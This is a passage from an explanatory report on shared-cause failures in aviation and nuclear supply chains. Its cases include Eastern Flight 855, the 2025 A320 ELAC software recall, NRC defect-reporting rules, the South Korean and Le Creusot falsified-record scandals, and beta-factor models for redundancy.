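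These employees check their own employer's work, and a company under pressure to deliver aircraft may in turn pressure them. Critics of delegation cite the 737 MAX. Boeing's staff had approved parts of its design on the FAA's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. In response, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the people who do this work at large manufacturers and bans interference with them.

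The door plug accident is weak evidence against delegation. The missed inspection was part of Boeing's own quality system, which a manufacturer would need even if the FAA delegated nothing. The FAA had also taken back one of the most important delegated tasks in 2019, when it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself. It certified the Alaska aircraft when the door plug's bolts were already missing and wall panels covered the place where they should have been.

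In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of these airworthiness certificates again, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production, where they would have a better chance of seeing an open door plug.

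## Faults shared by a whole aircraft fleet

An airliner has more than one engine and more than one flight computer so that it can still land if one fails. This works only if the others keep working. In 1983 mechanics made the same mistake on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines aircraft, and all three lost their oil on the same flight. In November 2025 Airbus suspected a software fault in about 6,000 aircraft, and regulators barred the affected aircraft from carrying passengers until airlines had fixed them.

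### Three engines without oil

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 with 172 people on board, left Miami for Nassau on the morning of 5 May 1983. Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that catches metal particles, which are an early sign of wear. Mechanics regularly swapped the probes so that a specialist could examine them. Two sealing rings on each probe kept the oil in. The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) describes how the aircraft took off without any of the six rings:

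1. The mechanics usually collected probes from the foreman's office with the rings already on. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them took three probes from the stock room. These had no rings, but their tags marked them as serviceable.
2. He fitted two of the probes by feel, in poor light, and a colleague fitted the third. Neither checked for rings, although their written instructions told them to put on new ones.
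3. They turned each engine over for about ten seconds and saw no leaks. Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show.

About 20 minutes into the flight, the oil pressure in one engine fell. The crew shut it down and turned back to Miami. The oil gauges for all three engines then dropped to zero. The crew suspected faulty gauges, because the captain put the chance of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions". Then the other two engines stopped. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and landed using it, with nobody hurt.

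The captain's estimate would have been too high if the failures had been independent. Eastern had changed more than 100,000 probes since October 1981 and knew of 12 earlier incidents, roughly one per 10,000 changes. At that rate, independent failures would have affected all three probes on one aircraft in about one check in a trillion. All three went wrong within about 35,000 checks because they came from the same stock room and both mechanics made the same assumption.

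After a series of engine failures in 1981, Eastern began checking the probes about every 22 flight-hours instead of about every 90. This gave earlier warning of a worn engine, but it also gave mechanics four times as many chances to make a mistake, and they usually checked all three engines in one night.

Eastern and the FAA knew about all 12 incidents. After the first few, Eastern rewrote the instructions. Eastern and the FAA blamed the later ones on individual mechanics, whom Eastern disciplined or retrained. The NTSB thought the number of incidents should have alerted managers to a wider problem.

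### Working on both engines

A later US rule, 14 CFR 121.374, is meant to keep one maintenance error from affecting both engines of a twin-engine aircraft. It dates from 2007 and covers flights far from a suitable airport, known as ETOPS flights. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, bars an airline from working on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make the system fail. If the airline can't avoid this, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise one technician doing both. In either case, a qualified person must then test the work.

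Using a second technician protects less than servicing the engines at different times. Two people worked on Eastern's engines, and both left out the rings. If Eastern had changed the probes on different nights, at least one engine would probably have kept its oil. A longer leak test would have revealed the mistake before take-off.

The rule also requires an airline to look for common causes if its engines shut down in flight too often. The limit is between 0.02 and 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on how far the aircraft fly from an airport. In 1982 Eastern's rate for the L-1011's engines was 0.27 per 1,000 flight-hours, excluding the chip detector incidents. The rule would not have applied to Eastern's aircraft, which had three engines, but a similar limit might have prompted an investigation that Eastern never carried out.

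### The one-in-a-billion standard

Maintenance rules protect the backups that designers provide. The main US design rule for aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, and its European equivalent set two tests for a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill many of the people on board.

Under the first test, no single failure may be catastrophic. The training company Sassofia (2024) explains that designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify relying on a single part by showing that it almost never breaks.

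Under the second test, a catastrophic combination of failures must be "extremely improbable", which the guidance puts at about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. Sassofia describes this as a failure that nobody expects to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of one type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion limit to a goal of less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failures that could each cause such an accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of the total, or one accident per billion flight-hours. The 100 is a round assumption, so the standard is less precise than it looks.

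Even rare shared causes can greatly raise the risk of total failure. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic pumps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a trillion, well within the limit. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that stops every pump, such as contaminated fluid, the chance rises to about one in a million, a thousand times the limit. Adding a fourth pump would barely reduce that chance, because the shared cause would stop it too.

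The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance on how to meet the rule, therefore warns that a single protective technique is seldom enough. Besides duplicating parts, designers may need to keep backups physically apart and warn the crew of failures. They must also allow for hidden faults, because a backup that has already failed unnoticed gives no protection.

### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps until they break. Software does not wear out, but a program with a design flaw may work for years and then fail every time a particular set of conditions occurs, as CrowdStrike's sensor did when a rule first used the 21st field. The program's reliability depends on how often those conditions arise, which engineers cannot know if they are unaware of the flaw.

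Testing cannot supply the missing probability, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years and even a thousand computers running day and night would need more than a century to accumulate that much testing. Any change to the software would also weaken the evidence already collected. Regulators instead look at how a company specified, wrote and tested its software, and ask for the most thorough work where a failure would be catastrophic. This makes flaws less likely but doesn't provide a probability for the calculation.

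Extra computers running the same program protect against random hardware faults. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. If three computers make the same calculation and vote on the answer, the two unaffected ones outvote the third. But if all three have the same design flaw, they can all give the same wrong answer.

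Aircraft makers guard against shared faults by using dissimilar computers. The Airbus A320's elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, normally take their commands from two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. If both fail, a different type of computer with different hardware and software can take over, so a flaw in the ELAC's program should leave the other type working. This protection is incomplete, because separate teams can misunderstand the same requirement, and experiments have found that independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. The backup must also take over before the faulty computer does serious damage.

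### The A320 recall of November 2025

The recall began with a short disturbance on one flight.

1. On 30 October, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of the agency's investigations, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds and that a switch between the two ELACs was probably under way.
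2. JetBlue traced the problem to one ELAC. Airbus then found that one model of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a software version called L104, according to the company's alert, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes.
3. On Friday 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+. European and US regulators made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to do the work before an aircraft's next flight, except that they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base.
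4. Over the weekend, airlines reloaded the old software. Airbus had estimated three hours for each aircraft, and many took less.
5. On Monday 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed work.

The regulators' orders were airworthiness directives, which require owners to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. Regulators usually consult the public first, but not always in an emergency. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) justified skipping consultation on the grounds that a faulty ELAC could move the elevators violently enough to break the aircraft. A backup computer might take over too late to prevent this.

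Europe's regulator, EASA, is responsible for the A320's design approval, so the FAA did not have to repeat the technical work. It ordered US airlines to follow the European directive with a few changes. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK have no comparable arrangement for the suppliers they both oversee.

Regulators grounded the aircraft before investigators had reached firm conclusions about the cause, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main standard for airborne software, suspects that the L104 software update added a feature that the other computer channels did not cross-check. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

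It was also unclear who was responsible for the software. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers, reports that Thales, which makes the ELAC, said the software behind the function in question was not its responsibility. Regulators could deal with Airbus without settling this first, because Airbus holds the approval for the whole design. The FAA dealt with Boeing in much the same way over Spirit's fuselages.

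### Why the rollback was quick

To comply with the recall, airlines only had to restore L103+, an older version that had already worked on the same aircraft. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Regulators accepted the loss of that improvement to remove what looked like a worse danger. EASA's July 2026 directive keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install newer ELACs that Airbus has approved for the aircraft.

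The second requirement was to know which aircraft had the faulty version. Airlines keep records of the equipment on each aircraft, but Airbus had no complete, up-to-date list of who was running which software. Its alert gave no serial numbers, according to Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), and airlines needed about a day to identify the affected aircraft. Several airlines then lowered their counts of affected aircraft. The FAA's directive covered 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 of them might need the fix.

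Staff installed the software by carrying a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connecting it with a cable. Airbus uses this method to prevent cyber-attacks, and it also makes it hard for a faulty update to spread to thousands of aircraft within minutes, the way CrowdStrike's spread to computers. But it slows repairs, and at least one large airline had too few data loaders. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, though fewer than the roughly 1,000 estimated early on.

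The disruption varied between airlines. All Nippon Airways cancelled 65 flights on the Saturday, according to Fortune (2025), while easyJet and Wizz Air finished the work without cancelling any, according to Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update*. The FAA put the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the US fleet, excluding new parts and lost flights.

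Finally, regulators had the authority to stop the aircraft from flying, so no airline could gain an advantage by delaying the repair. That authority was much easier to use because the repair was quick. Regulators can reasonably ground an aircraft for a few hours on a suspicion, but they would need much better evidence to ground half the world's A320s for months. Similarly, EU regulators could more easily order banks to suspend a technology service if the banks had a tested substitute ready.

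### Defects without a quick remedy

Pratt & Whitney, which makes engines for many newer A320s, could not fix a fault in its engines by going back to an earlier version. In July 2023 its parent company, RTX, disclosed that contaminated metal powder had been used in some engine parts, including turbine discs, the heavy rotating parts that hold the blades. The contamination could make a disc crack early, and a disc that breaks at full speed can tear through the engine's casing. To inspect a disc, mechanics must remove the engine from the wing and take it apart.

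In September 2023 RTX forecast that 600 to 700 more engines than planned would have to come off their aircraft for workshop visits by 2026. Each visit could take up to 300 days, much of it spent waiting for space or parts. RTX expected an average of 350 aircraft to be idle from 2024 to 2026, or about 380,000 aircraft-days in total. The recall of 6,000 A320s would have totalled 12,000 aircraft-days even if every aircraft had been grounded for two full days.

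Airlines keep spare engines, but only enough for ordinary breakdowns, which happen one at a time. A shared defect sends many engines to the same workshops at once, and the affected airlines all look for spares in the same market. Regulators set inspection deadlines according to how much each engine had flown, so many aircraft could keep flying while they waited for inspection. This spread out the demand for repairs but left some defective parts in service for longer.

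A fault in Airbus fire switches poses a similar problem. Pilots use these switches to shut down a burning engine, but New Zealand investigators concluded that one had almost certainly shut down a healthy engine by itself on an Air New Zealand flight in 2024. *New Zealand finds design problems with an Airbus jet switch* (Graham-McLay, 2026) reported in December that 13,651 aircraft had this type of switch and that investigators knew of seven such shutdowns in ten years. Nobody knows how many switches are faulty. EASA has ordered checks on some of the aircraft, but the investigators said these would not find every damaged switch.

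| | A320 flight computers | Pratt & Whitney engines | Airbus fire switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 6,000 aircraft | 600 to 700 extra engine removals (2023 forecast) | 13,651 aircraft fitted, number faulty unknown |
| Remedy | Earlier software, or a new computer | Inspection and new parts | Inspection now, redesigned switch later |
| Regulators' response | Repair before next flight | Inspections by set deadlines | Inspections of some aircraft |
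| Time needed | About three days for nearly all | Up to 300 days per engine | No date for the new switch |

Airbus is redesigning the switch but has not said when the new one will be ready. Until then, the main reason to let the aircraft fly is that they can land safely with one engine out. On a twin-engine aircraft the other engine has the same type of switch, so relying on this means assuming that the two switches won't fail on the same flight. Seven single-engine shutdowns in ten years support that assumption, but Eastern also had a record of single-engine shutdowns before all three engines failed on one flight.

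## Nuclear suppliers: defect reporting, shared audits and forged certificates

The A320 recall depended on Airbus telling airlines and regulators what it had found. US nuclear regulations require similar warnings from both a plant's operator and the companies that make its valves and cables, and a director who knowingly fails to give one can be fined personally. Operators also share the work of inspecting suppliers. But much of this system relies on certificates and test records, and in South Korea and France false records went unnoticed for years.

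### Quality rules for the whole supply chain

In the 1960s, as nuclear plants became more complex, a series of incidents and near-misses exposed weak controls on how companies designed and built them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government responded in 1970 with Appendix B to Part 50 of its nuclear regulations, which the NRC now enforces. Appendix B sets 18 criteria for the quality programme behind any part that matters for safety, including criteria for design, purchasing, testing, record-keeping and audits.

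Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* requires a nuclear plant's operator to use its contracts, where necessary, to make contractors and their subcontractors have their own quality programmes. A foundry that sells castings to a pump maker may therefore need written procedures, trained inspectors, and records that link each casting to its batch of metal and its test results.

### How a supplier reports a defect

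Part 21 of the same regulations, which dates from 1977, deals with defects that get through anyway. It covers "basic components", the parts a plant needs to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit a serious release of radiation. Operators, builders and suppliers of these parts must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the public's protection. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, the government's online edition of the rule, sets these deadlines:

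1. A company discovers that a part departs from its technical requirements. It has 60 days to work out whether this could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by then.
2. If the answer is yes, the company must tell a director or senior officer within five working days.
3. The director or officer must notify the NRC within two days. Fax is still the preferred method.
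4. A written report must follow within 30 days of the director or officer learning of the defect.

A company that uses all the time allowed first notifies the NRC of a defect about ten weeks after discovery. The actual delay can be longer, because "discovery" means completing the first document that identifies the problem, which may be some time after an employee notices it. These deadlines may suit a valve that a plant needs only in an emergency, but they would have been far too slow for CrowdStrike's faulty file, which did its damage in 78 minutes.

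A supplier that does not know enough about its customers' plants to judge the danger must tell the affected customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can judge for themselves.

Directors and senior officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC of a defect face a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. They are excused only if they know that someone has already told the NRC in writing. These penalties give them a personal reason to report even if doing so will cost the company sales.

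One report can warn every plant because it must give the number and location of affected parts, as far as the company knows them. Suppliers must keep a list of buyers for ten years after delivery, and the NRC publishes the reports. Airbus had no such list for its software in 2025. But reactors run for decades, so operators' records may be the only way to locate older parts.

Part 21 sets no deadline for repairs, and a case involving large valves shows how long they can take. In January 2013 the Tennessee Valley Authority reported a valve failure at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The factory had left the joint between the valve's stem and discs too loose, so a small pin took the strain and broke. In February the manufacturer, Flowserve, reported that other valves of the same type could fail the same way and advised operators to check theirs. Four years later, one of these valves failed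 in an emergency cooling system at the LaSalle plant in Illinois. LaSalle's operator repaired it, the NRC alerted every plant again, and the industry then agreed to list and repair its vulnerable valves.

### Using ordinary industrial parts

Many manufacturers have no nuclear quality programme and don't want one. A plant can still use their products through commercial-grade dedication, in which the buyer or a specialist company qualifies an ordinary part for nuclear use. The dedicating company identifies the part's critical characteristics, the features it must have to do its safety job. For an electrical relay, these might include the voltage at which it switches and whether it works during an earthquake. The company then verifies these characteristics by inspecting, testing or analysing the part after delivery. It may also visit the factory or study how the product has performed elsewhere.

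Under the eCFR, a part that passes counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear programme. The dedicating company also takes over the duty to report defects, because Part 21 exempts manufacturers of ordinary industrial parts. But if the relay's maker finds a fault two years later, it has no duty to tell the NRC and may not know that any of its relays are in a nuclear plant. It may also change the materials without changing the model number, so the buyer can't assume that the next batch matches the one it tested.

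Some parts are unsuitable for dedication because nobody can verify their critical characteristics after manufacture. If a part's safety depends on checks during manufacture, the buyer needs a supplier that performs those checks under a nuclear quality programme.

### Shared audits and peer inspection

Each operator is responsible for checking its own suppliers, but one valve maker may sell to twenty operators. Twenty separate audits would cost a lot, and the valve maker would have to keep answering the same questions. In 1989 US operators set up a joint body, now the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), to share the work. A team from several operators audits a supplier, usually about every three years, and the other members can use its findings. Each operator must still decide whether the audit covered the parts it buys.

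A joint audit team can bring more specialists and spend longer at the factory than one operator could afford. But if it misses something, every operator that relies on it misses it too. If an audit has an even chance of uncovering falsified records, five independent audits would all miss them about 3% of the time, while a single shared audit would miss them half the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because separate auditors would often look at the same documents. Operators can reduce the risk of a shared mistake, and keep most of the savings from joint audits, by changing the team's members each time and testing some parts themselves.

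The operators had already accepted a more intrusive arrangement for their own plants. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a relief valve stuck open and the staff cut back the emergency cooling water. Staff at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

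That December, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of problems from all their plants and shares the lessons. It also inspects and rates each plant about every two years, using a team that includes staff from other operators.

Nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to invite criticism from their competitors. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, so each had a stake in how the weakest performed. They also hoped to avoid even stricter government regulation. INPO embarrassed poor performers by showing their ratings to the heads of the other companies, but it did not make the ratings public. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the ratings into account when setting premiums.

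Peer pressure from INPO had less influence over a company that didn't mind being embarrassed, but it worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner, whose top executives left within months.

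Banks have weaker reasons to cooperate in this way, because they can gain customers when a rival's service stops.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012 the South Korean government announced that suppliers had forged quality certificates for parts in its nuclear plants. According to Power Magazine, such parts needed a certificate from one of 12 recognised international organisations. Eight suppliers had faked 60 certificates, which covered 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012. The parts were in at least five of the 23 reactors run by the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP).

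None of these parts was reported to be critical for safety. KHNP shut down the two reactors that had most of them and replaced the parts in the other three while those reactors kept running.

A more serious case followed in 2013, when a tip-off led investigators to control cables that carry signals from cooling and other systems during an accident. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* explains that a Korean testing institute had asked a Canadian one to do some of the testing. Some of the cable failed, and an employee of the Korean institute altered the result. KHNP therefore had the paperwork an auditor would hope to see, showing that an outside laboratory had tested the cable and passed it.

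In May 2013 the regulator ordered two reactors to shut down and barred two others, one in maintenance and one newly built, from starting until KHNP had replaced the cable. The regulator expected the replacement to take about four months. Two more reactors under construction had the same cable. Other reactors were already out of service, and *S. Korea halts two more reactors over faulty parts* (2013) reported that ten of the country's 23 were offline.

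The government had expected to have 80,000 megawatts of generating capacity that summer against demand of 79,000. With the shutdown, it expected capacity of only about 77,000 and considered rolling blackouts. The drop roughly matched the output of three of the affected reactors. Regulators ordered the shutdown despite the expected shortage, but it would have been harder to sustain if the cable had been in all 23 reactors.

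Investigators then checked documents across the industry. They found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more reactors, five of which were still under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Overall, about 1% of the documents were forged. An auditor who picked 50 at random would have had roughly a 40% chance of seeing a forgery, and would still have had to recognise it.

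Prosecutors indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice-president of its parent company, Kepco. In 2014 South Korea changed its nuclear safety law to let the regulator inspect suppliers and to require reports of parts that don't meet the rules. The reporting requirement resembles Part 21, but a duty to report defects works poorly against someone already hiding them. Honest employees and competitors may be more useful, so protecting people who report fraud is important.

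### Falsified records at Le Creusot

Creusot Forge, in eastern France, makes some of the largest steel parts in a reactor. It belonged to the reactor builder Areva. Most of Areva's reactor business later became Framatome, part of the French operator EDF. In late 2014 Areva told the French nuclear regulator, ASN, that the steel in the pressure vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville did not meet the required standard. ASN had Areva review the forge's work, which brought the irregularities to light.

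Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN rejected it as too superficial. ASN (2016) reported that a longer review found irregularities in the records of about 400 parts made since 1965, roughly 50 of which appeared to be in service in French plants. Some files had gaps or inconsistencies, and others contained altered manufacturing details or test results. Mediapart (2017) described "barred" files, in which the forge's internal records differed from those it gave the customer.

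The count later rose. ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* lists 87 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors, 20 affecting equipment for the new Flamanville reactor, and a few affecting a spare steam generator and containers for transporting radioactive material. ASN first examined the 23 that seemed most important for safety and soon cleared 21.

One of the other two kept a reactor at Fessenheim out of service for 21 months. It concerned a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to turn water into steam. The forge's internal records showed a deviation in how much metal it had cut off when making one of the parts, so nobody could rely on the documents that were supposed to prove the part was sound. EDF shut the reactor down in June 2016, and ASN suspended the steam generator's test certificate the following month. ASN lifted the suspension in March 2018, after Areva had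 shown that the part was strong enough.

In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to review every Creusot file for each operating reactor and submit the results at least two months before the reactor restarted from its next refuelling. This spread the work over the normal maintenance schedule. ASN reported that by the end of 2018 the review had found nothing that needed repair or immediate replacement. This is reassuring about the parts, but the practices had gone on for decades, which casts doubt on the inspections.

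ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) records 49 inspections at the site since 2005, although some came after the fraud was discovered. Inspectors who see only the customer's version of a file may find it complete and consistent. To detect the fraud, they would have had to compare that version with the internal one or test the steel.

The forge also supplied other countries. The NRC identified parts from the forge in 17 US reactors but had no immediate safety concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator has no safety concerns over Areva-supplied parts*. In late 2016 inspectors from the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Finland joined ASN at the forge. The NRC also examined how Areva's American company had handled the problem, including its duties under Part 21. The NRC had last inspected that company's predecessor in 2011.

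ASN let the forge resume making parts for French nuclear plants in January 2018, under extra monitoring. EDF began making unannounced visits to suppliers and cross-checking their work, ASN reported. In November 2018 ASN opened a website for reporting irregularities, which had received 22 warnings by the following May, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Neither change depends on the supplier's own account of its work, so both address the weakness the case exposed.

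### The cost of strict qualification

False records weaken the case for strict qualification but don't defeat it, because even in these cases the paperwork helped investigators identify the reactors that contained the suspect parts. Without it, they might have had to search every plant. The records were least reliable about quality, which a buyer can often check by testing the part. Commercial-grade dedication helps here because it requires the buyer to verify the part's critical characteristics, though the Korean cable case shows that the buyer also needs a laboratory it can trust.

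The rules may also drive suppliers away. In its guide *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, says the number of suppliers fell because plants were closing and a nuclear quality programme was expensive to maintain for what looked like a shrinking market. The industry now wants to build more reactors but has too few qualified suppliers.

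The two causes reinforce each other because much of the cost of a quality programme is fixed. Suppose a valve maker's programme costs $500,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue if its nuclear sales are $10 million, but 50% if they fall to $1 million, and the company will probably leave the market. Its customers then move to the remaining makers, so a defect at any one of them affects more plants. If 60 plants are split evenly among six makers, a defect at one maker affects ten plants, compared with thirty if only two makers are left.

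This argument is plausible, but the guide gives no figures that separate the effect of the rules from that of falling demand, and the trade body's members would save money under lighter rules. Some of the concentration also has other causes. Few companies can forge a reactor vessel, mainly because the presses are enormous and orders are rare, so simpler paperwork would not create many rivals to Le Creusot.

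Regulators and operators have several ways to qualify a part, and they place the burden on different companies.

| Route | Basis for trusting the part | Burden on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Full Appendix B programme | Audits of the manufacturer's nuclear quality programme | High |
| Commercial-grade dedication | Checks by the buyer or a specialist | Low |
| ISO 9001 with additions | An ordinary industrial quality programme, with the buyer filling the gaps | Moderate |
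| Appendix T (proposed in 2026) | A programme based on an international nuclear standard, for repeat builds | Moderate |

ISO 9001 is a general quality standard that companies in many industries already follow. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's method, the buyer compares the supplier's programme with Appendix B and adds whatever is missing. NRC staff had concluded in 2003 that the standard would need such additions. The method should attract more suppliers than requiring a full nuclear programme would, but it gives the buyer more work and more chances to overlook a gap.

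The NRC proposed going further in July 2026. Its Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, based on ISO 19443, an international standard for nuclear suppliers. Only applicants copying a design already built and operated could use it, and they would have to keep the same manufacturing methods. They would still have to audit their suppliers, but the NRC suggested it might no longer need to oversee those suppliers itself, since it would already have checked the design and manufacturing methods at the first plant.

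That reasoning works better for design faults than for fraud or carelessness. A proven design doesn't stop a laboratory from altering a test result, just as an approved design didn't keep the bolts in the Alaska Airlines door plug. But ASN's many visits to Le Creusot did not uncover the false records, so cutting government inspections might reduce detection only a little. It might reduce deterrence more, which is harder to measure. The NRC's chairman said in July that the agency hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

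## Shared faults in nuclear plants: digital controls and the French reactor fleet

Copying a proven reactor design, as the NRC's proposed Appendix T would encourage, saves money and work, but every copy shares any undiscovered faults in the design. The same problem arises inside a single plant, where identical pumps or computers back one another up. Nuclear engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much protection such backups give.

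### The beta-factor model

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and needs only one. Let *Q* be the probability that a pump fails when the plant needs it. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β (the Greek letter beta) of these failures have a cause that stops every pump at once, such as contaminated oil or a mistake in the maintenance manual. The remaining failures affect one pump at a time, independently. The chance that both pumps fail is then approximately:

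((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*

The first term is the chance that the pumps fail separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause stops both. With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.9 in 10,000 and the second is 5 in 10,000. The total of 5.9 in 10,000 is nearly six times the figure for fully independent pumps. For a larger group, the exponent in the first term rises to the number of pumps, but the second term stays the same.

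| Identical pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.90 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 in 10,000 | 5.01 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 in 10,000 | 5.00 in 10,000 |

A third pump lowers the risk by 15% and a fourth by less than 0.2%. Adding identical pumps can never bring the risk below 5 in 10,000, but halving β cuts it to about 3.5 in 10,000 with only two pumps. A plant can lower β by putting the pumps in separate rooms, servicing them at different times or buying two different designs.

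The second design can help even if it is less reliable than the first. If it fails 3% of the time but shares no causes of failure with the first, the chance of losing both is 3 in 10,000. It would have to fail almost 6% of the time before a second identical pump became the better choice. In practice, two designs usually share something, such as a power supply, so the advantage is smaller.

The nuclear industry led the development of these methods, starting with a 1975 reactor safety study, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a shared cause always stops every unit, although in a group of four it might stop only two. The NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1* also covers the alpha-factor model, which uses separate estimates of the fraction of failures that involve one unit, two units and so on. Failure records provide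 these fractions for pumps and valves, but not for safety software.

### Diverse backups for digital controls

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down if readings such as temperature or pressure become unsafe. It has several separate channels so that one broken part can't disable it. In older analog systems, engineers could usually assume that any shared fault would develop slowly, through corrosion or early wear, as the NRC explained in 1994. Staff then had a chance to find it before every channel failed. But if all the channels in a digital system run the same program on the same readings, a flaw can stop them all at once, so β for such a flaw is close to 1.

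In 1991 the NRC's staff proposed requiring some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup, in the NRC's words. The commissioners who head the agency approved a revised version in 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives four requirements for a company that wants approval for a digital safety system:

1. The company assesses whether the system has enough diversity and enough separate layers of protection to cope with a shared fault.
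2. It analyses the effect of such a fault during each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones.
3. If the fault could disable a safety function, the company provides a diverse backup and documents why the same fault is unlikely to disable that too.
4. The control room has independent displays and controls, different from the main system, so that staff can start the most important safety functions by hand.

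The backup can perform a different function from the main system if that function also keeps the reactor safe, and it can use lower-grade equipment if that equipment is good enough for the job. Many of the functions are also simple. A backup that only has to shut the reactor down can be much simpler than an airliner's dissimilar flight computers, which must keep the aircraft flying.

### Objections to required diversity

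J. Ernest Wilkins Jr., who chaired the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, criticised the staff's enthusiasm for diversity in a February 1994 letter, which the NRC published as *Diversity*. A plant's main system normally uses the best available equipment, so a different backup is usually less reliable. Wilkins asked whether a lift with a steel cable should have a rope as its backup. Diversity also requires more kinds of spare parts, more manuals and more training, and plant staff may not know the backup well when they need it. If two different instruments disagree, someone has to decide which is right.

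Wilkins did not oppose diversity in general. A steam-driven pump makes sense as the backup for an electric one because it protects against a known shared cause, the loss of electricity. Wilkins objected in the letter that the staff wanted protection against unspecified faults without weighing the costs. The beta-factor example shows why weighing them is hard. A less reliable backup can still be well worth having, but this depends on β, which nobody knew for software.

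The industry made a stronger version of the argument almost thirty years later. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, wrote on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute that the 1993 policy was written when experience and standards were lacking, and that both now existed. Designing and maintaining a second system made upgrades complicated and expensive, so plants kept obsolete equipment for longer. One operator had installed digital controls for its turbines and reactor water supply, systems that the policy's strictest requirements did not cover, and emergency shutdowns caused by those systems fell by 74% to 95%.

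Those figures are good evidence that digital controls are more reliable in everyday use, but weaker evidence about a protection system, where the concern is a rare flaw that appears only in unusual conditions.

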